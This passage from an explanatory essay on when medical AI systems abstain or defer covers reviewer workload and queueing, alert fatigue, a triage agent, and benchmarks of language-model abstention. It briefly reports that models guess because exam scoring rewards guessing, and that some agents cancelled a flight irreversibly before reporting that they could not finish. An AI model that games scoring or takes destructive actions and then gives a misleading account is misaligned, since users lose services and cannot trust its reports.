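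Suppose the screen shows a high score for pneumonia, a low score for COPD and "the model defers to you" for heart failure. The clinician attributes the patient's breathlessness to pneumonia and prescribes antibiotics. If the patient also has heart failure, it goes untreated because nobody prescribes a diuretic.

Experience with such tools may help. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in practice, missed treatments rose from 30% to 43%, compared with a rise from 35% to 37% among the 78 who had. The researchers did not test this difference for statistical significance. The experienced group was older and included more physicians.

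Mammography has long used computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious spots on the image. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that people searching mammograms missed many cancers when the software placed no mark. A missing mark means the software found nothing, so it is not an abstention, but a radiologist used to such software could easily read an abstention the same way. Wording may also matter. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the marks with a message beside the image and found that changing the message affected how well people detected cancer.

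An experiment outside medicine had a more encouraging result. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 members of the public whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. The AI had deferred on all 80 photographs. People were right 58.4% of the time when told nothing about the AI, and 61.9% when told only that it had deferred. The researchers think people took the deferral as a sign that the photograph was difficult, so they concentrated harder.

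The two experiments differ in what the abstention covered. In the wildlife test, the AI abstained on the only question it was asked. In the hospital test, it answered some questions about a patient and abstained on others, so the answers it gave could have drawn attention away from the ones it withheld. An abstention on a whole mammogram is more like the wildlife test, while a drug-renewal system that clears five checks and abstains on the sixth is more like the hospital test. This is only a guess based on two studies, and Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results would hold for other data or for experts.

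### Reviewers receive the hard cases

Cases that are hard for the AI also tend to be hard for people. Without AI, the clinicians in the hospital experiment made 76% of treatment decisions correctly for the diseases on which the AI was mostly right, but only 62% for those on which it was mostly wrong. They missed 15% of needed treatments in the first group and 31% in the second. In the wildlife experiment, people who did not see the AI's prediction were right on 66.3% of the photographs the AI had classified correctly, but only 50.5% of those it had misclassified, which is about chance level.

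A reviewer's average error rate is therefore too optimistic for the cases on which a system abstains. A programme whose radiologists miss 10% of cancers overall should expect them to miss more than 10% of the cancers in the abstention queue. This affects the threshold because the reviewer's miss rate largely determined when direct recall was better than review in the earlier calculation with a fallible reviewer.

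The harder mix of cases may also slow the work. In PRAIM, radiologists took about twice as long to read cases without a prediction as cases tagged normal. A department that calculates its capacity from the average reading time will overestimate how many abstentions it can handle.

### How does a queue grow?

Suppose a programme screens 1,000 people a day and its reviewers can handle 100 abstentions a day. If the system abstains on 8% of cases, the reviewers have capacity to spare. But cases arrive irregularly and some take longer than others, so a queue still forms at times. In the simplest model of a queue, with *a* cases arriving per day and a capacity of *c* per day, the average wait before a review starts is

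wait = (a / c) / (c − a) days

If the system abstains on 8% of cases, the wait is 0.8/20, or 0.04 of a day. At 9.5%, it is 0.95/5, or 0.19 of a day. The wait is almost five times as long, although the number of abstentions has risen by less than a fifth.

| Abstention rate | Cases per day | Average wait (days) | In an eight-hour working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 0.01 | 5 minutes |
| 8% | 80 | 0.04 | 19 minutes |
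| 9% | 90 | 0.09 | 43 minutes |
| 9.5% | 95 | 0.19 | 1.5 hours |
| 9.9% | 99 | 0.99 | 7.9 hours |

If 10% or more of cases are passed to a clinician, the wait keeps growing. At 11%, the queue grows by 10 cases a day, so 300 people are waiting after 30 working days.

The model assumes that cases arrive at random at a steady average rate, that review times vary randomly around a fixed average, that the team works like a single reviewer who takes cases in order of arrival, and that nobody is ever absent. Real programmes depart from these assumptions, usually in ways that make waits longer. At an abstention rate of 8%, if the reviewers lose one day to illness, 80 cases pile up, and the spare capacity of 20 a day clears them in four working days. At 9.5%, 95 cases pile up and the spare capacity is only five a day, so clearing them takes 19 working days.

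Harder cases have a similar effect. If each review takes 10% longer than planned, capacity falls to about 91 reviews a day. The average wait then doubles to 0.08 of a day when 8% of cases are passed to a clinician, and the queue grows without limit at 9.5%.

Whether a wait matters depends on the patient. An extra hour makes no difference to a woman whose next mammogram is two years away, but it could be dangerous for someone whose blood pressure has collapsed.

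### Alert fatigue

Long queues can also make clinicians read cases less carefully. People who receive many unimportant alerts begin to pay less attention to all of them, including the important ones, an effect called alert fatigue.

*From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence from patient monitoring on what happens to cases passed to clinicians. In one study of intensive care, only 15% of alarms were clinically relevant. In studies of remote monitoring and decision-support software, clinicians overrode 37.9% to 59.6% of alerts. In Tele-HF, a trial of telephone monitoring for heart failure, the average patient in six months set off 35 alerts that required staff to make contact. At that rate, a clinic with 500 such patients would receive about 96 alerts a day. The monitoring did not reduce deaths or hospital readmissions.

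Mammography has had the same problem. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* describes a test on films from 1996 in which the software marked 64% of cases at least once. The sample contained far more cancers than ordinary screening, but most of the marked cases must still have been healthy. Readers were more likely to recall women whose films had marks, though this may be partly because readers and the software responded to the same features.

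These override rates show that clinicians receive so many alerts that they have to filter them, which the software was supposed to do. The rates do not prove that clinicians had alert fatigue. If 85% of alarms are irrelevant, a nurse who ignores most of them may be making the right decision every time. Evidence of fatigue would have to show that clinicians dismiss more of the *important* alerts as the total number rises, and none of these figures shows this.

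A later heart-failure trial, TIM-HF2, had physicians on duty around the clock to respond to patients' readings, and deaths were 30% lower than in the comparison group. The trial differed from the earlier ones in other ways too, but the result suggests that monitoring can work when enough people are available to act on the readings.

### An agent that sorts cases by urgency

Kim and colleagues tested whether a language model could reduce the number of alerts. Their system, Sentinel, runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and assesses readings that patients take at home, such as blood pressure, blood oxygen and weight. It looks up the patient's records and rates the reading as an emergency (contact within an hour), urgent (within a day), something to monitor (review within 14 days) or not an issue. Sentinel never abstains from giving a rating, but its ratings determine which cases reach a clinician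 and how soon.

Six clinicians rated 500 past readings, with three clinicians rating each one. At least two of the three agreed on 467 readings, and their majority rating became the reference. Sentinel matched this reference on 324 readings (69.4%), rated 105 too urgent (22.5%) and rated 38 not urgent enough (8.1%).

The researchers compared Sentinel with two simpler methods. One used fixed limits, such as a maximum blood pressure, and the other adapted its limits to each patient's recent readings. The next table shows the results per 1,000 readings, counting emergency and urgent ratings as alerts.

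| Per 1,000 readings | Alerts | Unnecessary alerts | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 308 | 111 | 26 |
| Fixed limits | 535 | 317 | 4 |
| Adapted limits | 88 | 47 | 182 |

The fixed limits produced about 10 more unnecessary alerts than Sentinel for each additional case they caught. If a miss is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary alert, the fixed limits are the better choice, provided clinicians read all 535 alerts with full attention. If the extra alerts led clinicians to dismiss a tenth of the genuine ones, the fixed limits would catch no more cases than Sentinel does with fully attentive clinicians.

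The clinician ratings used as the reference are inconsistent. Two clinicians agreed on a reading's rating only 59.7% of the time, and clinicians who saw a reading again repeated their own rating 75.8% of the time on average. Some of Sentinel's apparent errors may therefore be defensible. To check, two physicians re-examined the 17 readings that Sentinel rated at least two levels above the majority rating.

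| Verdict on Sentinel's rating | First physician | Second physician | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| Debatable | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Too urgent, as the majority had said | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that none of the 17 was a genuine over-rating. But in the six cases called "debatable", the physician chose a level between the majority's and Sentinel's, so Sentinel still overstated the urgency. The physicians also read Sentinel's full reasoning before they decided, which may have swayed them. Nobody re-examined the 88 readings that Sentinel rated one level too high or the 38 it rated too low, although a rating that is too low can leave a sick patient without help.

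AnsibleHealth, the company that developed Sentinel, paid for the study, and all six clinicians were among the paper's authors. The study used past readings and did not measure whether patients did better.

### What should a handover contain?

One of the 17 readings was an 87-year-old woman's weight of 72.05 kg. Most of the clinicians rated it as not an issue. Sentinel's output showed that she had left hospital the day before and that her usual weight was between 66.75 and 68.8 kg. In a patient with swollen limbs who takes diuretics, such a rapid gain suggests that fluid is building up. One physician then rated the reading urgent and the other rated it an emergency.

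The clinicians had access to her weight chart and hospital history too, but they typically spent 7 to 28 seconds on each reading. A handover can help by putting the decisive facts first, but it can also mislead if the software selects facts that favour its own conclusion.

The wildlife experiment suggests withholding the software's uncertain prediction from the clinician. Accuracy averaged 57.8% when people saw the prediction and 60.2% when they did not. On photographs that the AI had got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, worse than chance. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy more than correct ones raised it, because people already tended to agree with the AI where it was right. But in the survey by LaRocco and colleagues, most clinicians wanted a summary of the options when a case was ambiguous. A programme could accommodate both findings by asking the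 reviewer to record a first opinion before the software shows its prediction.

For the woman who reported bruising while taking apixaban, a handover might look like this:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Open question | Is it safe to renew apixaban? |
| Reason for the abstention | She reports unusual bruising |
| Missing information | Date and result of her last kidney test |
| What the software has concluded | Nothing; the bruising has not been judged harmless or serious |
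| Deadline | Her tablets run out on Wednesday |
| Responsible person | The named physician on duty, then a named deputy |

The fourth item is meant to prevent the misreading that Jabbour and colleagues suspected. A clinician who reads "The model defers to you" learns who has to decide, but not that the disease is still possible. The deadline matters because a physician with 95 cases in the queue cannot tell from the order of arrival which patient will run out of tablets first. No study described here has tested a complete handover of this kind, so a clinic should try it on its own reviewers before relying on it.

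### Should capacity move the threshold?

When too many cases are waiting for a clinician, the easiest remedy is to make the system abstain less often. One view is that this must never happen, because a woman's risk of cancer doesn't depend on how many radiologists are available. Staffing should therefore not determine whether a radiologist reads her images or the system clears her automatically. Adjusting the threshold for abstaining also hides the shortage, since managers see a short queue and conclude that they have enough staff.

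Passing a case to a clinician does not protect the patient until someone reads it. Until then, she has neither a decision from the software nor a review by a clinician, and she may be worse off than if the software had decided.

Both positions fit the threshold rule, because A, the cost of abstaining, includes the harm of waiting. With the earlier values, a review costs 1 and sending home a woman with a 2% chance of cancer costs 2. If long delays raise the cost of a review to 3, sending her home has the lower cost. But a programme could cut its staff, let delays grow, and then cite the delays as a reason for fewer reviews.

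The case for a new threshold therefore depends on whether the wait does any harm. In breast screening, an increase in the average wait from 0.04 to 0.19 of a day leaves A almost unchanged, so it does not justify a new threshold. In remote monitoring, the same increase takes the average wait from 19 minutes to an hour and a half, past Sentinel's one-hour limit for emergencies. Even there, moving emergencies to the front of the queue would be better than no longer referring them.

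Bondi and colleagues based the threshold on capacity from the start, using a cap on deferrals like the one Pietraszek proposed. Their 1% cap reduced the human work from about 302 hours a month to about three. This is a sensible trade-off when an error means overlooking a zebra. In medicine, the same cap would have to come with an estimate of how many extra patients the software will wrongly send home.

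A programme has other ways to shorten a queue. At an abstention rate of 9.5%, inviting about 840 people a day instead of 1,000 would bring the wait back to 0.04 of a day, but would postpone screening for the other 160. The programme could also recall the women with the highest scores without a review, though this would cause some false alarms and would free little time if few of the waiting cases have high scores, as is likely in screening. If the programme still has to raise the lower limit of the abstention range, it should decide in advance how far it may go and who can authorise the change, and have radiologists read a random sample of the newly released cases to count the cancers among them.

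## Do language models abstain when they should?

The breast and eye software described so far abstains because its developers gave it thresholds or quality checks. A language model has neither unless someone adds them. Given a description of a patient, it may write a diagnosis, a question or a statement that it cannot tell, depending on its training and the wording of the prompt. Several research groups have tested whether models abstain on the right cases. Most tests use exam questions or written cases about people with symptoms, so they show how models handle missing evidence but not how the models would perform in a screening programme.

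### Refusal and abstention

A chatbot can withhold an answer because of policy or because it lacks evidence. If a man asks how to get opioids without a prescription, it may refuse because its developer trained it not to help with that. This refusal works like a denial, because no medical detail he could add would change it. If another man asks whether his chest pain is serious, the chatbot may abstain and say that it cannot tell without knowing how long the pain has lasted, and his answer could settle the case.

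The wording of a reply often doesn't show whether a model is refusing or abstaining. "I can't advise on this, please see a doctor" may reflect a rule against medical advice or a lack of evidence. A test that counts every such reply as an abstention gives credit to a model that declines all medical questions, including those it could answer safely. Refusal and abstention also need separate tests. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety benchmarks measure whether models refuse malicious requests, but not whether they stop when a well-meant task turns out to be unsound.

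### Why do models guess?

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models guess partly because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it abstains on the other 40 and about 70 if it guesses, but guessing also adds about 30 wrong answers.

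Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. At 75%, the guesser in the example scores 60 + 10 − 90 = −20, while the model that admits ignorance still scores 60.

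This is Chow's rule on a different scale, and a single target for every answer suits an exam better than screening. The earlier mammography example set penalties of 100 for a miss, 5 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. Compared with abstaining, a correct ruling therefore lowers the penalty by 1, while a miss raises it by 99 and a false alarm by 4. A test that matched these penalties would set a target of 99% for "healthy" and 80% for "cancer".

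The scoring rule removes a reason to guess, but a model can follow it correctly only if its confidence is calibrated.

### Exam questions with a missing fact

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, took 1,007 questions from US medical licensing exams and 1,000 from a private question bank. They used GPT-4.1-mini to remove the most important fact from each question and added an option to abstain. The next table shows how often four models chose that option on the licensing questions when told to reason step by step without worked examples.

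| Model | Complete question | Key fact removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.6% | 32.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.8% | 2.7% |

Abstention rates differ much more between models than between the two versions of a question. Qwen2.5-7B abstained often, even on most of the complete questions. Some of those abstentions were sensible, since it got only 53% of the complete questions right when it could not abstain.

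Abstaining is not always right when a fact is missing, so human annotators rated a subset of 50 questions. They judged that a clinician would abstain on 38 of the 49 questions with usable ratings. The models tested on this subset, all from the Qwen family, abstained on 5 of those 38 and on 2 of the other 11.

This is a small sample of older models, and the prompt discouraged abstention with a statement that one option was correct and an instruction to make a "best effort" to select it. The full results list an abstention rate of exactly zero for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions in every licensing-exam setting. I would not rely on those zeros, because in one setting GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each have exactly the same accuracy with and without the key fact, which suggests a recording error.

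*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi et al., 2026) introduces MedQAbstain, a benchmark that removes the correct answer from each multiple-choice question and adds the option "I abstain", so that abstaining is the only defensible choice. The instructions describe abstaining as a safety decision with clinical consequences. The models still rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question and showed only the options.

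Models' habit of guessing on exams may partly explain why they fail to abstain when they should. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi et al., 2026) found that some large models chose the right answer more than half the time with the question hidden, because the structure of the options revealed it. Guessing from such clues can raise a model's score on an ordinary exam, but a patient's case does not contain them.

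### Is the missing information needed?

Abstaining whenever a result is missing would also be a mistake, because some missing results could not change the decision. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) used 16 scoring systems from clinical guidelines to test whether models can identify such cases.

One of them, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk. The patients in the following examples have none of the factors that the table leaves out.

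| Known | Unknown | Possible totals | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 80, high blood pressure | Diabetes | 2 or 3 | High risk |
| Aged 60, high blood pressure | Earlier stroke | 1 or 3 | Unable to determine |
| Aged 60, normal blood pressure | Diabetes | 0 or 1 | Not high risk |

The system can rule if the lowest possible total reaches the threshold or the highest possible total falls short of it. Otherwise, it should abstain.

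The researchers wrote 94 cases and tested eight models, each only on the scoring systems it could explain correctly. When the cases had complete information, the models got 93% to 100% of them right. The next table shows four models' accuracy on incomplete cases with a plain prompt and with a cautious one. The cautious prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, warned that a wrong answer would have terrible consequences, and told the model to choose "unable to determine" if unsure.

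| Model | Ruling possible, plain | Ruling possible, cautious | Should abstain, plain | Should abstain, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 85% | 11% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 43% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 93% | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 62% | 64% | 86% |

With the plain prompt, GPT-5.2 gave a ruling in nearly nine of ten cases where the facts did not allow one. Its improvement came from step-by-step reasoning, since it also scored 57% with that instruction alone. Llama 4 Maverick abstained more often when it should have, but also abstained on more cases it could have decided.

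Across all models and prompts, those that did better on cases where they should abstain tended to do worse on cases they could decide. But the cautious prompt did not make GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 do worse on the cases they could decide, so Watanabe and colleagues go too far when they conclude that reducing premature rulings inevitably increases unnecessary abstention. Still, the best of those three models ruled on almost a quarter of the cases where it should have abstained.

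In 102 of the 125 wrong answers with step-by-step reasoning, the model filled in a plausible value for the missing item, usually by assuming that a condition the text did not mention was absent. Asking the models to check their own answers did not help. The benchmark is small, with about 30 cases of each kind per model, and one physician created and verified the cases. But the correct answers follow from arithmetic, so there is little room to dispute them.

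### Diagnose, ask or hand over

When a model should not decide a case yet, it has to choose between asking a question and handing the case to a clinician. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested this choice with 50 synthetic patients from a public dataset, covering 49 diseases. They showed each patient's record with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the available evidence, for a total of 200 evidence states. The models were not told how much evidence was still hidden.

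The model could diagnose the patient, request more information or defer to a clinician. If it requested information, it chose one question from a list of those unanswered for that patient and received the answer from the record. It then had to diagnose or defer. The table shows the first choices of three models.

| Model | Diagnose | Ask | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% |
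| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |

The three models did not all make the same choice in 137 of the 200 states, so what happens to a patient could depend heavily on which model a clinic uses. Differences in settings may have contributed to the disagreement, because the researchers turned off GPT's reasoning but left the other two models on their providers' defaults.

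Given the full record, Qwen still returned a request for more information in 25 of 50 cases, Gemini in 3 and GPT in 1. Such a request is not necessarily a mistake, because the record held only what was in the dataset, and a doctor might want a blood test that was not included. But the dataset had no more information to provide, so software built around such a model would need a rule for handling requests that cannot be met.

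### Did the extra choice help?

Yang and Wu also ran Qwen on the same 200 states with only two choices, to diagnose or abstain.

| Qwen's final result | Two choices | Three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| Abstained or deferred | 63 | 67 |
| Asked when nothing was left to reveal | Not possible | 25 |

With the third choice, coverage fell from 68.5% to 54% and selective risk rose from 23% to 28%, so more reliable diagnoses did not make up for the lower coverage. The third choice turned 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses into deferrals or correct diagnoses, but it also lost 43 of the 105 correct ones. Under the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, the three-choice version is better only if the penalty for a wrong diagnosis is more than 13.5 times the reward for a correct one. At that penalty, both versions score far below zero, so deferring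 every patient would score higher.

Yang and Wu report one clear improvement. Wrong diagnoses on complete records fell from 9 to 2, but half of those records ended in a question that nobody could answer. On incomplete records, wrong diagnoses rose from 23 to 28.

Most of these errors came after Qwen had asked a question. It was right for 32 of the 37 patients it diagnosed immediately, but for only 46 of the 71 it diagnosed after asking a question. The patients it asked about were probably harder, but it could still have deferred them after getting an answer, and it often did not.

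Qwen also gained little by choosing the question itself. The researchers repeated the 105 cases in which it had asked a question that the record could answer, this time revealing a randomly chosen item. Qwen then made 60 diagnoses, of which 40 were right. Its own questions had led to six more correct diagnoses and five more wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing the question had a clearer effect on how often Qwen made a diagnosis than on how often its diagnoses were right.

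These results come from 50 invented patients, and the two comparisons tested only Qwen. The dataset gives each patient's diagnosis but not the best action at each stage, so the experiment cannot show which deferrals were justified. It does show that adding "ask" to a model's options can make the whole system worse, so a clinic should measure the effect on final decisions before assuming that it won't.

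### Too urgent or not urgent enough

Patients who use a chatbot directly are usually deciding whether to see a doctor and how soon. In *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), 11 models answered patients' messages as each patient gradually revealed more. At each stage the right reply was to ask for information, advise self-care, recommend an ordinary appointment or recommend urgent care. The main test covered 269 stages from 123 cases.

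The models did worst at asking for information. When a question was the right next step, they asked it and held back other advice only 19.0% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and clear about what to do raised this to 33.5%. The most common error was recommending an ordinary appointment straight away.

Hua and colleagues give the example of a user who writes only that they feel dizzy. ChatGPT-5.5 told the user to sit down and sip water, listed more than a dozen signs that would warrant an ambulance, and asked its questions at the end. Each part is medically reasonable, but a dizzy person has to find the next step in a long reply, and the abstention is of little use if they can't.

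The next table shows four models' errors with the short instruction. The last column includes patients whose case needed more information first.

| Model | Urgent cases not sent to urgent care | Other cases sent to urgent care | Needed a clinician, not told to see one | Told to see a clinician without good reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 16.5% | 5.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.7% | 8.3% | 4.8% | 48.0% |
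| Gemini Pro | 37.3% | 6.0% | 63.7% | 14.6% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 56.9% | 0.5% | 26.0% | 44.7% |

GPT-5.5 missed few emergencies but sent many people to a doctor too early. Gemini Pro did the opposite. HuatuoGPT-o1, a model built for medicine, missed more than half of the urgent cases, so medical training does not guarantee good triage.

The researchers used GPT-5.5 to reconstruct the cases from real and simulated consultations and to classify the replies. Two people checked 120 of the classifications; one agreed with 95% of them and the other with 85%. The length limit may have cut off some replies before the recommendation, particularly without the short instruction. The differences between individual models are therefore less certain than the finding that the models are generally weak at asking questions.

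Hua and colleagues also cite a structured test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026). ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. Changing the threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other, so the tool has to become better at telling the cases apart. The test used complete written cases, so it did not measure whether ChatGPT Health would have asked the right questions.

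### Models that act through tools

Language models increasingly act as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks. An agent that rules prematurely can change a record or send a message before anyone reads its answer. AgentAbstain tests whether agents stop when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces outside medicine. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should carry out one and stop on the other. For example, an agent has to write a briefing on the approved 2024 version of a document, but in the second task the registry lists the 2025 version as approved.

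An agent gets credit for a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so it scores 0% if it always acts or always stops, and at most 25% if it decides at random. Of the 17 models tested, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. How well a model abstained was largely independent of how well it completed ordinary tasks.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe a failure that can occur only when a model takes actions as well as answering questions. Some agents that were asked to cancel a flight and book another cancelled first, then found no suitable seat and reported that they could not complete the task. The final message reads like an abstention, but the traveller no longer has a flight. A drug-renewal agent could make the same mistake by cancelling an old prescription before finding that a physician had to approve the new one. A programme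 should therefore count outcomes by what the agent did as well as what it reported.

The tasks were artificial and each model attempted them once. Another language model, GPT-5.4, judged the written answers, though ordinary software checked the actions.

### Do newer models do better?

All these tests predate the newest models. Two later comparisons include some of them, but neither isolates abstention.

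The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports on a test of 200 radiology cases in which models rated their confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". The 16 models included Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and Muse Spark 1.1. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 on a measure that combined accuracy with confidence, and the best model scored 758. The total does not show how much of a model's shortfall came from wrong diagnoses and how much came from being too sure of them.

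Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* scores 20 models on 900 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 73.5, followed by Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro with scores from 71.1 to 68.5. The benchmark could not reliably separate these five. Llama 3.1 8B came last with −116.6, worse than a system that escalated every patient.

The comparison with escalating everyone is useful because it shows whether the model's rulings are worth having. But the scores depend on Cortico's own rules. In a blind review, those rules failed three criteria, mostly because of one group of cases. Cortico set that group aside and repeated the review on new cases, where the rules passed five of six criteria. GPT-5.2 led the first version of the benchmark but did badly in ClinDet-Bench when it should have abstained, so a high rank on one safety test is weak evidence that a model abstains well.

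### Options, training and software

The easiest remedy is to give models an explicit option to abstain. Machcha and colleagues found that adding one raised the models' uncertainty more than removing a key fact did. However, they measured uncertainty by the size of the conformal set, which can also grow because there is one more option to include. In the step-by-step setting, GPT-4.1-nano's set grew from five answers to six by one of their two measures, so it contained every option both times. The MedQAbstain result also shows that models can ignore the option to abstain. The option is still worth including, because a model that can only answer with a diagnosis has to guess when it is unsure.

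More reasoning does not reliably help either. It helped GPT-5.2 with the scoring systems, but Machcha and colleagues found that Qwen models abstained slightly less often with "thinking" mode on.

Training could change the behaviour more deeply. A developer can use the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues as a reward, which is similar to the penalties in unlabelled abstention. The training cases matter as much as the reward. If "abstain" is the correct answer in every case with missing information, the model will learn to abstain whenever something is missing, even when the available facts are enough to decide the case. Training on pairs like those in AgentAbstain, or on the two kinds of incomplete case in ClinDet-Bench, would penalise that shortcut. None of the medical tests above compared a model before and after such training, so its benefit for patients remains unproven.

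The surrounding software can also enforce an abstention, whatever the model writes. For a scoring system, the model could mark each item as present, absent or unknown, and ordinary code could calculate the lowest and highest possible totals. If the threshold lies between them, the code would abstain. The model would still read the record, though, and if it marked an unmentioned stroke as absent, the code would be working from a wrong input. The software could therefore accept "absent" only with a supporting quotation from the record, and otherwise treat the item as unknown.

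The software that runs an agent can block an action until the necessary checks have succeeded. For example, a drug-renewal agent could read records freely, but its command to send a prescription would work only if the patient had a recent kidney test and no safety question was unanswered. Liu, Zhang and colleagues mention a similar checkpoint proposed by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, who evaluated it on 144 scenarios.

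I think software enforcement is the strongest of these remedies when someone can specify the condition in advance, because it doesn't depend on the model detecting that it lacks information. It is much weaker against dangers nobody anticipated. For example, a patient may mention in passing that she has started taking a herbal medicine, which no required field covers. The programme then depends on the model to identify the remark as important and on a clinician to read it.
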